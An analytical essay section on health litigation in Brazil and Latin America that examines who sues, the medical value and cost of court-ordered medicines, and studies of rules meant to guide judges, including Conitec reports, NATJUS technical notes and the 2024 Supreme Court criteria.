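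Distance from the capital seems to matter in some states and not in others. Curitiba produced 65% of the suits in Nisihara and colleagues' Paraná study and Recife about 30% of those in Pernambuco, although each city has only about a sixth of its state's people. The Paraná study covered only federal courts, which may be easier to reach from Curitiba. Porto Alegre, as noted, produced less than its share.

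Biehl and colleagues object that officials and scholars treated findings from a few places, mainly São Paulo, as a national pattern. Their objection has merit. Rio Grande do Sul accounted for about half of the country's health suits around 2011, according to a press count they cite, so it would represent Brazilian claimants of that time better than São Paulo would. But both sets of findings can be roughly right. Most claimants in São Paulo had to find a private lawyer, and those who managed it were mostly middle class, while public defenders were widely available in Rio Grande do Sul and many poorer people sued there. This fits the argument that the cost of suing determines who sues. It fits less well with Ferraz's broader 2009 claim that litigation in Brazil serves people who are already better off.

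### The medical value of what claimants win

A drug won in court may do little good or save a life, whether the claimant is poor or middle-class. To measure the benefit of drugs won in Costa Rica, Norheim and Wilson found 192 claims for medicines in the constitutional chamber's files for 2008, about half of them successful, and randomly selected 37 of the successful ones. They then looked up each drug in published trials and cost studies.

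They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or an equivalent longer period in worse health. A drug was high priority only if the illness was severe, the drug added more than one QALY, each added QALY cost less than the country's yearly income per head (about $10,800), and good trials supported all this. Drugs that fell short went into medium-priority and low-priority groups, and drugs without proper evidence counted as experimental.

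Only one of the 37 winning claims, for the heart drug carvedilol, was high priority. Ten were medium priority, 18 were low and eight were experimental. Sunitinib, for kidney cancer that has spread, is a fairly typical low-priority case. It gives a patient about a fifth of a QALY, at a cost of $74,000 per QALY. The same $74,000 spent on HIV drugs would buy more than sixty QALYs at the prices Norheim and Wilson use.

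The result depends partly on the rule that a drug must pass every test to count as high priority. Six of the 37 wins were for trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that adds about one and a half QALYs. It missed the high-priority group only because each QALY costs nearly $19,000. Norheim and Wilson say a severe illness and a large benefit could reasonably make up for a high price. In that case, high-priority wins would rise from one to seven, but low-priority and experimental drugs would still account for 26 of the 37.

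Rodríguez Loaiza and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2016, when the chamber had begun to take independent medical advice. They covered every claim that year rather than a small sample. Claimants won 98 of 128 cases. Of those 98, 15 were for high-priority drugs and 61 (62%) were for low-priority or experimental ones.

Uruguay looks similar on a smaller scale. *Health in the Courts of Latin America* (Ferraz, 2018) discusses a study by Lucía Berro Pizzarossa and colleagues, which covered 42 claims for medicines that Uruguayan courts decided in 2015. Claimants won 74% of them. In at least eight cases, the judge ordered a drug that the country's health system had already assessed and rejected as poor value for money.

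These findings fit poorly with the second prediction. People in Costa Rica can sue without a lawyer or a fee, so the prediction implies that they would sue for cheap medicines as well as expensive ones. The 2016 files include a few suits for cheap medicines, such as one each for omeprazole, a common stomach medicine, and gabapentin, for epilepsy and nerve pain. But expensive new cancer drugs dominate, probably because Costa Ricans have less need to sue for ordinary medicines. The government spends around 7% of national income on health, compared with about 4% in Brazil, and Ferraz describes the public system as much more comprehensive. The 2016 study also covers only medicines off the official list, so it would have missed any suits for listed ones.

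Court files probably also make litigation look worse than it is because they leave out some strong claims. Before suing, a Costa Rican patient must exhaust the appeals inside the Caja, the social security fund that runs public health care, and the Caja grants some off-list drugs itself. The cases that reach judges tend to be the doubtful ones, such as when a local committee sided with the doctor and the central committee refused. Drugs of high value can also drop out of the files once the authorities accept them. After HIV patients won in 1997, the Caja put antiretroviral drugs on its list, so later patients could get them without suing.

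None of this shows who the claimants were. Norheim and Wilson had no information on their wealth, but point out that all the claimants were seriously ill, which a fair judgment of the rulings should take into account. Ferraz expects Costa Rica's claimants to have a different social profile from Brazil's because Costa Rica's procedure is open. This is plausible, but Ferraz cites no data.

### Care already promised and care beyond the list

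Much of the disagreement about equity comes from counting claims for care the rules already promise together with claims for something extra. A poor claimant who wins promised care gets what everyone was already entitled to, and officials can extend the benefit to other patients by keeping that promise. A claimant who wins something extra gets more than other patients, and extending it to all of them would take a new decision and often a lot more money.

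The 56% figure for Rio Grande do Sul is a share of medicines, not suits, so it does not show that most litigation there was for promised care. Claimants asked only for on-formulary medicines in 41% of suits, only for off-formulary ones in 27%, and for both in 32%. So 59% of claimants wanted at least one medicine that the state had not agreed to supply.

A drug's listing on the formulary doesn't always entitle a particular patient to it. More than half of the on-formulary medicines in the sample came from the list of costly "exceptional" drugs, which the SUS supplies only to patients who meet national treatment guidelines. Of the 820 people who asked for medicines from that list or from the state's own list of special medicines, 481 had first requested them through the health service (59%, although the article prints 68.7%). The others may have had good reasons to go straight to court, but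 their suits are weaker evidence that the system had failed them. Ferraz's point about patients who want a particular brand of a listed drug also applies here, since about a quarter of the orders that specified the form of the drug were for a brand-name product.

Even so, a large share of these suits seem to be about broken promises, and the cost figures support this. The median suit in Rio Grande do Sul was for medicines worth $185 a month. That is cheap for a health ministry but was about 60% of the state's minimum wage, and most claimants needed the medicines indefinitely. The average suit there also covered nearly three medicines, which spread the effort of suing over several benefits. In Pernambuco, by contrast, 98.5% of suits were for a single drug.

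Poor claimants don't necessarily sue for care they have already been promised. In Paraná, claimants' median family income was modest, yet only 14.5% of the medicines they requested were on the national list. Two-thirds of the requests were for a brand name, and six companies made the products in 62% of the suits. Nisihara and colleagues did not count state lists, which makes their share look lower than the one from Rio Grande do Sul, and federal courts may attract more expensive claims. Even allowing generously for both, most of these families were asking for medicines beyond what they had been promised. Whether that helped or harmed equity depends on who would otherwise have had the money, which spending records may show.

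The newest evidence on promised care comes from a study of 3,049 Brazilian court cases from January 2022 to April 2025, reported in *Mais da metade dos medicamentos pedidos na Justiça* (Collucci, 2026). Of the medicines that patients asked for, 57.5% already had Conitec's endorsement for use in the SUS. The law gives the SUS six months to make an endorsed medicine available, but a related analysis by the organisation that ran the study found that medicines took about 30 months on average to reach patients. Officials first have to write or update the treatment guidelines, then buy the drug and organise its supply.

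The organisation, Interfarma, represents research-based drug companies in Brazil. Its members benefit when the SUS buys newly endorsed drugs sooner, and it suits them to blame lawsuits on slow officials rather than on the price or marketing of new drugs. Conitec endorses drugs for particular illnesses and patients, so if the researchers matched only drug names, they would have counted some claims for other uses as promised care. Collucci's report doesn't make clear how they matched the claims.

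On the delays, however, the health ministry's own response largely supports Interfarma. The ministry announced that 23 advanced cancer drugs would become available in 2026, some after a wait of up to 12 years, and that 112,000 patients would benefit. This confirms that the SUS has left many endorsed medicines undelivered for years, though not the 57.5% figure.

Collucci describes a physiotherapist from Londrina, Paraná, who learned in February 2023 that she had breast cancer. Her doctor prescribed trastuzumab emtansine, which Conitec had endorsed and the SUS should have been supplying from March 2023. The drug cost almost R$20,000 a month. She sued in January 2024, won access at the second hearing, and took the drug until February 2025. Patients in Costa Rica and Uruguay also sued for this drug and won, but in Costa Rica it was not on the official list. The country's list, not the drug or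 its price, therefore determines whether a claim is for promised care or for something extra.

Colombia has the largest body of claims for promised care, because most health tutelas between 1999 and 2005 were for benefits already in the claimant's package. The official counts record those benefits far better than they record claimants' incomes, so they don't show whether poor Colombians sue as often as others. Filing costs almost nothing, which should bring in poorer people, but in those years members of the subsidised plan had a smaller package and so fewer promised benefits to sue for.

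Claims for promised care, the kind closest to a challenge claim over an AI decision, are easier to justify than claims for something extra, but they can still favour people who are able to sue. If the SUS takes 30 months to deliver a drug and a court takes three, patients who sue get it more than two years before the rest. Some patients can't even start a case. Luciana Holtz, head of the cancer patients' organisation Oncoguia, told Collucci that SUS doctors sometimes won't prescribe a drug that their hospital doesn't normally stock. Without a prescription, those patients have almost no chance in court, and they don't appear in any study of court files.

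## Spending records and what court orders displace

Court files show which patients won a medicine, but not where the money for it came from. An order for a poor patient can still harm equity if it takes money from a clinic that serves poorer ones. Ferraz thought some of the money did come from such services. Brazilian governments have recorded their spending on court orders since the mid-2000s, and the totals have risen steeply. It is much harder to establish how much of that money would otherwise have gone to other patients.

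### The vaccine comparison

In the first seven months of 2008, Brazil's federal government spent R$48 million on court-ordered medicines, about 1% of its medicines budget, according to the health ministry data that Ferraz cites. That was about three times what it spent on them in all of 2007. Some states spent more than the federal government in 2007, including São Paulo (R$300 million), Rio Grande do Sul (R$78 million) and Minas Gerais (R$40 million).

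Ferraz's best-known comparison is between the R$400 million that São Paulo spent on court orders the following year and the cost of a federal vaccination programme. The health ministry had just announced that it would vaccinate all 3.2 million children born in Brazil each year against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The programme would cost roughly the same amount, but the ministry could not afford to introduce it fully until 2010. The vaccine cost R$125 per child, so the R$11,400 spent on the average claimant would have vaccinated 91 children.

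This shows that R$400 million could do a great deal of good elsewhere, and that a useful programme was available at about that cost. It doesn't show that lawsuits held up the vaccine, because São Paulo paid for the court orders and the federal government was going to pay for the vaccine. The federal government was spending about R$82 million a year on its own court orders, a fifth of the programme's cost. That money would have covered about 660,000 children, which is still a lot but makes for a much weaker comparison than the original. Brazil did introduce the vaccine in 2010, so the court orders can at most have delayed it.

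Cost per person is also a poor guide to value. Ferraz reports that in 2006 the federal Family Health Programme, which sends primary care teams to households, cost R$2 billion for 82 million people, or about R$24 each. The federal HIV programme cost R$1.3 billion for 135,000 patients, or about R$9,600 each. On this measure HIV treatment looks almost as extravagant as São Paulo's court orders, although Norheim and Wilson use HIV drugs as their example of good value. A fair comparison would need the health gained per real spent on each, which Ferraz did not have.

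Bernardinis, Gubert and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare judicialization*, make a more extreme comparison of the same kind. They studied 676 suits against the city of Campo Grande, in Brazil's Centre-West, and put the average cost of treatment at R$2,184 a month. They concluded that a year of treatment won in court cost 2,467 times the R$10.62 that the three levels of government must together spend, at minimum, on medicines per resident per year. But the R$10.62 is an average over all residents, most of whom need little or no medicine in a given year, so treatment for almost any serious chronic illness would look wasteful beside it.

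### Growth since 2008

Federal spending on court-ordered medicines has since become a large part of the medicines budget. The most recent complete series of spending figures is in CMED's *Relatório de Análise de Impacto Regulatório* (2026). CMED, the federal body that sets ceiling prices for medicines, has a reason to stress the cost because its report proposes lower ceilings for court-ordered purchases. But the totals come from the health ministry, and Curto, a federal government lawyer, gives the same ones.

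| Year | Court orders | Federal spending (R$ million) | Average per order (R$ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,521 | 1,118 | 443 |
| 2021 | 3,661 | 1,735 | 474 |
| 2022 | 4,511 | 1,809 | 401 |
| 2023 | 4,900 | 2,242 | 458 |
| 2024 | 4,887 | 2,732 | 559 |

Court-ordered spending in 2024 was about 33 times the annual rate of 2008. Consumer prices rose roughly two and a half times in that period, so the real increase was more than tenfold. This spending is now over 10% of the federal medicines budget. The number of orders stopped growing in 2024, but spending still rose because the average order cost 22% more.

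According to Curto, ten medicines accounted for 69% of the R$9.8 billion that the ministry spent on court orders from 2020 to January 2025. The first on CMED's list is eculizumab, a treatment for rare blood and kidney diseases, at R$1.8 billion, followed by Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, at R$1.2 billion. Federal spending fits the prediction that people sue mainly for expensive treatments, but the federal government made only 573 of the 9,467 court-ordered purchases that Brazil's public purchasing databases recorded in 2022. States made nearly 60% and municipalities 35%, and many of their orders were far cheaper. The Campo Grande average, for example, was R$2,184 a month, or about R$26,000 a year.

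*Bitter Pills* (Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo, 2026) reports that São Paulo's state government spends about US$300 million a year on court orders, nearly 5% of its health budget. Ferraz's figure for 2008 was worth about US$200 million. The real has since lost much of its value against the dollar, so spending grew more in reais than in dollars. *Legal access to medications* (Chieffi, Barradas and Golbaum, 2017) reports that suits of all kinds against the state health department rose by about 63% between 2010 and 2014.

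The federal totals don't always match. Curto's table gives R$1.7 billion for 2021, but the text of the same presentation gives more than R$2.2 billion, for 5,736 patients. Korkes and Maluf (2021), in *Increasing costs from bladder cancer in the Brazilian Health System*, give R$1.3 billion for 2018, which would mean spending fell before rising again. They also say the money treated only 1,300 patients, or R$1 million each. That is more than double the average order in 2020, so their patient count is probably too low.

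Spending totals after 2024 will be harder to compare with earlier ones because that year the STF approved an agreement on which level of government pays. The federal government now pays the full cost of suits for off-formulary drugs that cost at least 210 minimum wages a year, about R$297,000 in 2024. For drugs that cost between seven and 210 minimum wages a year, it refunds 65% of what states and municipalities spend. Federal spending could therefore rise because the federal government has taken over some of the states' costs.

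The newest spending figures cover only some medicines. The Ministério da Saúde (2025) counted R$1.84 billion up to 22 August 2025 for ten heavily litigated medicines and Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Late in 2026, Correio do Povo's *Judicialização da saúde mobiliza R$ 2 bilhões em medicamentos de alto impacto* reported R$2 billion for high-cost medicines and R$823 million in court-ordered spending on drugs for rare diseases. These figures are not evidence that spending has fallen from the 2024 total of R$2.7 billion, which covered every medicine.

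A single drug can now change the federal government's annual bill for court-ordered treatment. In 2025 the ministry had 216 active cases over Elevidys. It had complied with 15, at a cost of R$192 million, or nearly R$13 million per child. It estimated that complying with the other 201 would cost R$2.95 billion, more than it had spent on all court orders in 2024. In August 2025 the Brazilian medicines regulator suspended the drug as a precaution, after three patients who had received gene therapies using the same manufacturer's technology died of liver failure.

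Colombia has better records of suits than of their cost. The number of health tutelas rose more than twelvefold between 2000 and 2025, but spending did not necessarily rise with it. Colombian insurers receive a fixed sum per member to provide the benefit package. When a judge orders an operation that the package covers, the insurer pays for it from that sum, and public spending doesn't change. Only orders for care outside the package drew directly on public money. CMED considers Colombia the country most like Brazil in the volume of health suits and their effect on the health system, but a count of tutelas can't show whether their cost has grown as it has in Brazil.

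### Prices under a court deadline

A court order for a medicine that the state already buys can still cost extra because officials have to buy it in a hurry. In São Paulo, an ordinary purchase takes 30 to 180 days to prepare, while a court usually allows 1 to 10 days for delivery. Officials who fail to deliver risk fines and personal liability, and the judge can seize public funds, but officials face no similar penalties for paying too much.

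*Sourcing under Sanctions* (Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo, 2026) uses the São Paulo health department's purchasing records from 2009 to 2019 to compare urgent and ordinary purchases of the same item by the same purchasing unit, allowing for changes over time. Urgent purchases cost 5.4% more and attracted 5.4% fewer bidders. Courts ordered more than nine in ten of the urgent purchases, so the price difference is close to the extra cost of a court order. On R$1 billion of spending at urgent prices, the difference would come to about R$51 million.

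CMED quotes a much larger price gap of 31% to 44%, from an earlier study of the same state and years. In *Bitter Pills*, the gap is 17.3% between purchases of the same item, but about 5.4% when the purchases are also from the same purchasing unit and year. Much of the apparent cost of urgency therefore seems to reflect which offices handle urgent purchases, since some offices pay more for everything. Korkes and Maluf say that medicines cost four times as much when a government buys them individually, but they cite no study, and the São Paulo data don't support anything close to that.

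Since 2009, patients in São Paulo have also been able to ask the health department for a medicine without suing. If a scientific committee approves, officials buy it urgently but face no penalty if they fail. Court-ordered purchases cost 29.5% more than committee-approved ones. The committee may favour medicines that are easier to buy, so Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo discarded the cheapest or the most expensive of its purchases to test how much this could matter. The gap shrank to between 15.9% and 21.1%, and the margin of error on the lower figure includes zero.

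If court-ordered medicines cost about 5% more than ordinary purchases and at least 16% more than the committee's urgent ones, then the committee's purchases must have been roughly a tenth cheaper than ordinary ones, which is surprising given the rush. The two comparisons use different samples, which may explain some of the difference. But the low prices also suggest that the committee's purchases were easier to make in ways that the trimming did not remove, and the 5.4% figure is probably the better guide to how much court deadlines add to prices.

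Suppliers don't appear to be exploiting the deadline. When the same firm sold the same item to the same unit under both kinds of urgent purchase, its prices did not clearly differ. But the committee's orders were 3.3 times larger, and different firms usually won them. Court orders arrive one patient at a time, so the state loses its bulk discount and often buys from a different supplier. A health department that could combine several patients' orders, or keep a stock of commonly litigated drugs, might avoid much of the extra cost without denying anyone treatment.

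This study leaves out drugs that the state buys only under court order, which make up much of the federal bill. Court orders brought in nearly all of eculizumab's Brazilian revenue in 2020. Between June 2022 and March 2023, the health ministry held six tenders for Zolgensma to satisfy court orders and paid the ceiling price of R$5,647,616.65 each time. CMED argues that such sales remove the manufacturer's reason to offer the SUS a discount. If CMED is right, other patients lose the money spent on the order and also wait longer for the drug to reach the formulary. But the ministry did agree a deal for Zolgensma in March 2025, with payment tied to results, so heavy litigation doesn't always prevent negotiation.

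CMED has also estimated how much would have been saved in 2022 if court-ordered purchases had been capped at comparable ordinary prices from 2021, where such prices existed. Using national averages weighted by quantity, the saving was 27.6%, or R$226 million. Comparing prices only within each state gave 18% to 19%. Both estimates probably overstate how much litigation adds to prices. A ceiling set at the average lowers every price above it without raising those below it, so the calculation would show a saving even if court-ordered purchases cost no more than others on average. The 2021 prices were also a year out of date. The figures imply that the national estimate covered only about R$820 million of purchases, less than half of what the federal government alone spent on court orders in 2022.

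### From gross spending to displacement

CMED compares the R$2.7 billion in federal spending on court orders in 2024 with spending on Farmácia Popular, a programme that subsidises common medicines at private pharmacies. CMED reports that the two cost about the same, but that the programme reaches more than 25 million people and the court orders fewer than 6,000. Like the vaccine comparison, this one uses gross spending. To know what other patients lost, one has to subtract what the government would have spent on the claimants anyway and any new money it raised to pay for the orders.

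Suppose a court orders a drug that costs R$2,184 a month, the Campo Grande average. Without the order, the patient would have taken a listed drug costing R$400 a month and needed hospital care averaging R$300 a month (both figures are invented). The order then adds R$1,484 a month to public spending. If legislators add R$1,000 a month to the health budget to cover it, the other R$484 comes out of other patients' care. The health those patients lose is the opportunity cost, and its size depends on what officials cut. A welfare office would have to do the same calculation in staff hours. An hour spent on a complainant's file takes no time away from other people's cases if a reviewer would have checked that file anyway, or if the office hires someone to do it.

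The first subtraction is smaller than the share of listed medicines suggests. In São Paulo, Chieffi and colleagues found that public programmes supplied about 29% of the medicines people claimed between 2010 and 2014. But 81% of the prescriptions for the costly medicines in this group departed from the national guidelines, so the state would normally have refused them. Excluding those leaves about 19% that the state should have supplied anyway, and their share of the money was probably lower because the basic medicines are cheap. Interfarma reports a higher share for more recent cases, which would allow a larger subtraction if it is right.

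Claimants who win an off-formulary drug often give up a listed one. In Campo Grande, 94% of the requests were for medicines that had an alternative in the SUS, so the net cost was the difference in price between the two. Savings from avoided hospital care are harder to trace because they don't appear in the records of medicine purchases, but they could be substantial for some claims. The medicine requested most often in Campo Grande was enoxaparin, which prevents blood clots, followed by two types of insulin together. Patients who go without either can end up in an emergency ward. The saving is much more doubtful for Elevidys, which Brazil's regulator had approved on the condition that the manufacturer supply further evidence that it works.

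Some orders cost little or nothing because the medicine never arrives. Bernardinis and colleagues found that the city had delivered only 42% of the medicines requested, with a median wait of 146 days after the decision. Purchasing problems explained most of the failures, but in 71 requests the patient had died, and in 86 the doctor had stopped the treatment. Multiplying the number of court orders by medicine prices would therefore overstate spending considerably. The federal series avoids this problem because it records what the ministry spent on the orders it fulfilled.

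There is some evidence on where the remaining money comes from. According to *Bitter Pills*, São Paulo pays for ordinary purchases from a dedicated budget and for urgent ones with money diverted from elsewhere, so in the short run court orders there take money from other uses. Not all of it has to come from health care. CMED reports that some judges have seized dividends and shares that the federal government holds in state companies, and that the Treasury has recorded about 500 such cases since 2022. If legislators enlarge the next year's health budget, the diversion lasts only a few months.

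Trends in programme budgets don't settle the matter either. The health ministry puts Farmácia Popular's 2025 budget at R$4.2 billion. If CMED is right that the programme cost about R$2.7 billion in 2024, it grew by more than half in a year, just after court-ordered spending had reached its highest recorded level. That would be surprising if lawsuits were depriving the programme of money, but the programme might have grown even more without them, and CMED's comparison may be imprecise.

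The prediction that some of the money would come from programmes with poorer users therefore has only partial support. Court orders diverted money, at least in São Paulo for a time, but this doesn't show that the patients who lost out were poorer than the claimants. Ferraz called for research on opportunity costs in 2009, but in 2026 CMED was still arguing mainly from gross totals.

Small municipalities would probably be the best place to look for what court orders displace. A single expensive order can take a noticeable share of a small town's medicines budget, and officials can't predict when it will come. Researchers could compare changes in clinic stocks, vaccination rates and hospital admissions after an order with changes over the same period in similar towns that received none. They would have to follow the towns into the next budget year to see whether new money made up the loss.

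## Before-and-after studies of rules meant to guide judges

If court orders take money from other patients, judges could limit the damage by refusing treatments that experts consider ineffective or poor value. Brazilian authorities have been trying to get judges to do this since at least 2010, when the STF told them to prefer treatments that the SUS already offered over experimental ones, and to order only medicines registered with Anvisa, the medicines regulator, according to Curto and Gurjão's summary in *Federalização das Ações de Saúde*. Researchers who later read the STF's own health decisions concluded that the justices made little real use of the criteria they had set.

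Congress has since created an expert commission and passed a 2018 law on how judges should reason. Courts have brought in medical advisers, and the STF has made strict criteria binding. The commission's effect on judges is well documented. The evidence on the law and the advisers is weaker, and there is very little yet on the binding criteria.

### Conitec's reports

Congress created Conitec through Law 12.401 of 2011, largely in response to health suits. Before then, health ministry officials assessed treatments mostly among themselves, without a clear timetable, and did not have to publish the results. Conitec weighs a treatment's benefits against its costs and publishes its reports. A secretariat in the ministry makes the final decision and can depart from Conitec's recommendation only in exceptional circumstances. Under the same law, the SUS has to supply only what is on its official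 lists.

Legislators hoped that judges would trust this more open process and stop overriding it whenever a patient had a prescription. This hope had some basis, since studies of English and Canadian courts suggested that judges there defer more to health authorities whose decisions are transparent and based on evidence.

Wang, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Health technology assessment and judicial deference to priority-setting decisions in healthcare*. They drew a random sample of suits filed between 2011 and 2015 in three state capitals, São Paulo, Porto Alegre and Florianópolis. They chose capitals because the government's best-prepared lawyers work there, so any effect of Conitec would probably show up. The sample contained 5,831 claims for medicines, which led to 13,263 decisions, including appeals. Of the claims, 71% were for off-formulary medicines.

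Their main method was an interrupted time series. For each medicine that Conitec had assessed, they counted months from the date of its report, which they set as month zero. They calculated the share of decisions that patients won each month, and tested whether that share jumped at month zero or its trend changed afterwards. If judges were paying attention to the reports, patients should have started losing more often after a negative one.

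The estimated drop in patients' success rate after a negative Conitec report was half a percentage point, well within what chance would produce. At the first interim stage, patients won 96.3% of claims for medicines that Conitec had rejected, 97.4% for those it had endorsed, and 89.1% for those on which it had not yet reported.

Analogue insulin, the most frequently claimed treatment in the sample, is an example. In September 2014 Conitec advised against it, because there was too little evidence that it worked better than the human insulin the SUS already supplied, and because supplying it to everyone would cost more than R$16 billion over five years. Patients won 94.6% of 932 decisions before Conitec's report and 95.7% of 418 after it.

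An average over many medicines could hide an effect on a few, so Poirier, Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues (2025) looked separately at the ten most litigated treatments in the same data, in *Treatment-specific interrupted time series analyses of judicial deference to health technology assessment*. Patients won 96.2% of decisions on the five treatments that Conitec rejected and 96.4% on the five it endorsed. Over five years, the margin of error for the change in patients' success rate after a negative report ran from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about two, so a large effect on judges is very unlikely.

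The win rates for some treatments moved in the opposite direction from Conitec's decision. The rate for ranibizumab, an eye drug, rose by almost ten points in the month after Conitec rejected it, while the rate for prostate cancer hormone therapy fell by 27 points after an endorsement. Both changes later disappeared. The win rate for enoxaparin was 14 points below its expected level 30 months after a rejection. This could be a real effect, but the margin of error runs from 0.4 to 28 points, and with two tests on each of ten treatments, one such result could easily be due to chance.

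These data end in April 2016, when Conitec was still new, and cover only three cities in the country's richer south. Win rates also leave out people who chose not to sue after a negative report, although anyone with a 96% chance of winning had little reason not to.

Poirier and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that judges didn't know about the reports or understand them. That can't be the whole explanation, because litigants mentioned a Conitec report in 1,130 of the judgments that Wang and colleagues read, and judges used one as evidence in 26. In 68% of the decisions that ordered off-formulary treatment, the only evidence the judge mentioned was the patient's prescription. Poirier and colleagues also suggest that a judge deciding between one sick person and a government tends to help the person, and treats each order as an exception even when there are thousands. This seems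 more convincing, and it would apply even to a judge who had read the report carefully.

### The 2018 law on judges' reasoning

In April 2018, Brazil's Congress passed Law 13.655, which requires judges who decide on public policy to consider its practical difficulties, including the authorities' budgets. To look for an effect, researchers collected 3,753 judgments on children's and adolescents' health claims from state courts across the country, dated from March 2014 to February 2020. Claimants won all or part of what they asked for in 96.86% of them.

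The researchers' statistical models mainly compare regions, so they don't measure how much the win rate changed after the law. The totals still make a big change unlikely. Judges refused 118 claims in the whole period, and 1,544 of the judgments came after the law. Even if all 118 refusals had come after the law, claimants would have won more than 92% of the later cases.

The researchers also read 74 of the judgments closely, from before and after the law, and found no mention of the law. The results might have been different for adults, because the constitution gives children priority and judges may be especially reluctant to refuse them. But Wang and colleagues found much the same results for the general population in the years just before the law.

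Judges cited a technical opinion in only 10.5% of the cases. They did so most often in the Southeast and Central-West, the regions where they also refused most claims. This could mean that expert advice leads to refusals, or that judges who are already sceptical seek it out.

### Advice on individual patients

Conitec's reports assess a treatment for a whole group of patients. Brazilian courts can also ask units called NATJUS for advice on the particular patient who is suing. Doctors and pharmacists in these units write a short technical note for the judge. The Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo runs the national unit under an agreement with the health ministry and the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts.

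In *Impact evaluation of technical notes issued by NATJUS on healthcare judicialization*, Correia, Paula and colleagues (2025) compared notes with judges' interim rulings in 225 cases and found that they agreed in 75.6%. Judges granted 115 of 132 claims (87%) when the note supported the patient and 38 of 93 (41%) when it opposed the patient. In the earlier Conitec study, patients won 96% of first rulings even on medicines the commission had rejected, so judges seem to give much more weight to a note about the patient than to a general report about the drug.

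The comparison is imperfect because the two samples come from different years and courts, and a judge who asks for a note may already doubt the claim. The judge and adviser may also agree simply because the claim looks weak to both. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out such explanations.

They also estimated the savings from the notes by using a model to predict how judges would have ruled in cases without a note if they had received one. The result was about R$1,313 per case per year, or R$111 million for all the notes issued from 2020 to 2022. That is a little over 2% of what the federal government alone spent on court orders in those years. The estimate leaves out the later cost of caring for patients who were refused treatment. The hospital that writes more than half of the notes also took part in the evaluation, so it had an interest in a good result.

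Advice can also help before anyone sues. In *Institutional strategies as a mechanism to rationalize the negative effects*, Chagas, Provin and colleagues (2020) studied a state capital in the Central-West where pharmacists began reviewing patients' requests for unlisted medicines in 2006. A second unit, which advised public prosecutors, opened in 2009. In a sample of 511 suits from 2003 to 2015, the medicines in each suit cost less after the units opened, and fewer suits were for on-formulary medicines. After the second unit opened, more suits were for off-formulary medicines that had no substitute in the SUS. These changes are consistent with the units settling the easy cases and leaving the hard ones to the courts. But the study had no comparison city, and a lot else changed in Brazilian health care over those thirteen years.

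### The binding criteria

In September 2024 the STF decided two cases that it calls Theme 6 and Theme 1234. Theme 6 is the ruling, mentioned earlier, that courts should generally refuse off-formulary medicines. The justices decided it by ten votes to one, according to Nóbrega, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) in *Brazilian Supreme Court’s Decision On The Provision Of Non-Incorporated Medicines*. To win an exception, a claimant needs a medicine that Anvisa has registered, and must prove six things:

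1. The health authority has already refused to supply the medicine.
2. Conitec rejected it unlawfully, has taken too long over it, or has never received a request to assess it.
3. No medicine on the official lists could be used instead.
4. Randomised trials, or systematic reviews of trials, show that it is safe and works.
5. The patient can't do without it, as a detailed medical report explains, including which treatments the patient has already tried.
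6. The patient can't afford it.

The second condition affects Conitec's influence the most. Conitec has 180 days to assess a medicine and can take 90 more (Carvalho and Tomelin, 2025, *Judicialização, equidade e terapias de alto custo*). If it lawfully rejects the medicine, the patient should lose. The judge may review whether Conitec followed the rules, but not whether it was right about the medicine. If judges had applied this condition in 2014, most of the patients who won analogue insulin after Conitec rejected it would have lost.

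Claimants must go to the health department before going to a judge, because without a refusal a court has nothing to review. The instructions to judges, as compiled by TJRJ, Rio de Janeiro's state court, require them to consult NATJUS, or another expert where no NATJUS unit exists, before ruling. The judge's duty to notify the health authorities after granting a medicine is the only part of the procedure designed to help patients who haven't sued, and it is much weaker than a structural order.

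Theme 1234, which includes the agreement on which government pays, also settles which court hears the claim. Patients must sue in federal court if the off-formulary medicine costs 210 minimum wages a year or more, and otherwise in state court. The threshold could affect patients' chances, since federal judges in Wang and colleagues' sample refused 16% of claims at the first interim stage, compared with 7% for state judges. Poirier and colleagues suggest that federal judges know more about health law.

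A second binding precedent, number 60, requires officials and judges to follow three agreements between the federal, state and municipal governments on handling requests and suits, according to Aith (2024) in *Nova 'governança judicial colaborativa' para judicialização de medicamentos no Brasil*. Theme 1234 also provides for a national platform, which Veiga (2026) describes as a single record of requests for medicines, the prices governments paid and how the patients fared, open to patients, judges and public defenders in real time. If it works as planned, researchers will no longer have to collect court files by hand.

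The STF extended much of this to private health insurance in September 2025, in ADI 7265. About a quarter of Brazilians have a private plan. The regulator, the ANS, keeps a list of treatments that every plan must cover. A 2022 law had also required plans to pay for unlisted treatments that were scientifically proven to work or that Conitec or a respected foreign agency recommended. An association of health plans challenged the law, and the STF upheld it but added conditions.

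A plan member now needs a prescription for a treatment that Anvisa has registered, strong scientific evidence that it is safe and effective, and proof that nothing on the ANS list is a suitable alternative. Treatments that the ANS has rejected or is still considering don't qualify. The member must ask the insurer first, and the judge must consult NATJUS and may not rely on the prescription alone. Unlike SUS patients, plan members don't have to show that they are unable to pay.

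### First results

It is too early to say how well judges are following the new criteria. *Judicialização da saúde no Brasil* (2025), a paper by the law firm Demarest, reports that Brazilians filed 663,864 new health suits in 2024 against public and private defendants combined, 16.8% more than the year before. More than two-thirds of 2024 had passed before the STF ruled, so the figure is mostly a baseline.

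Judges have also needed time to understand the rules. In July 2025 the Minas Gerais state court (TJMG, 2025) published guidance for judges who were unsure how to apply Themes 6 and 1234. Researchers studying Ituiutaba, a municipality in the same state, preliminarily concluded that Theme 1234 had sharply reduced court orders against the local government for medicines that weren't its responsibility. This helps the municipality's budget, but some of those orders may now fall on the state or federal government.

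The largest claim so far comes from the Attorney General's Office (AGU), which defends the federal government in court. The legal news site Justiça em Foco (2026) reported in November in *AGU evita R$ 1,6 bilhão em despesas e garante critério técnico* that the office had avoided R$1.6 billion in spending and secured the use of technical criteria in the SUS. By comparison, the federal government spent R$2.7 billion on court orders in all of 2024.

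The AGU is the defendant's lawyer reporting its own success, so it has a strong incentive to present a large number. Avoided spending is also harder to count than actual spending, because it depends on how many of the refused claims patients would have won under the old rules and how many of those orders the government would have fulfilled. The price of the medicine a patient requested isn't a reliable guide to either. Campo Grande delivered only 42% of the medicines that patients had sued for, and an AGU legal opinion (2026) sets out how the health ministry should close a backlog of inactive files on court orders.

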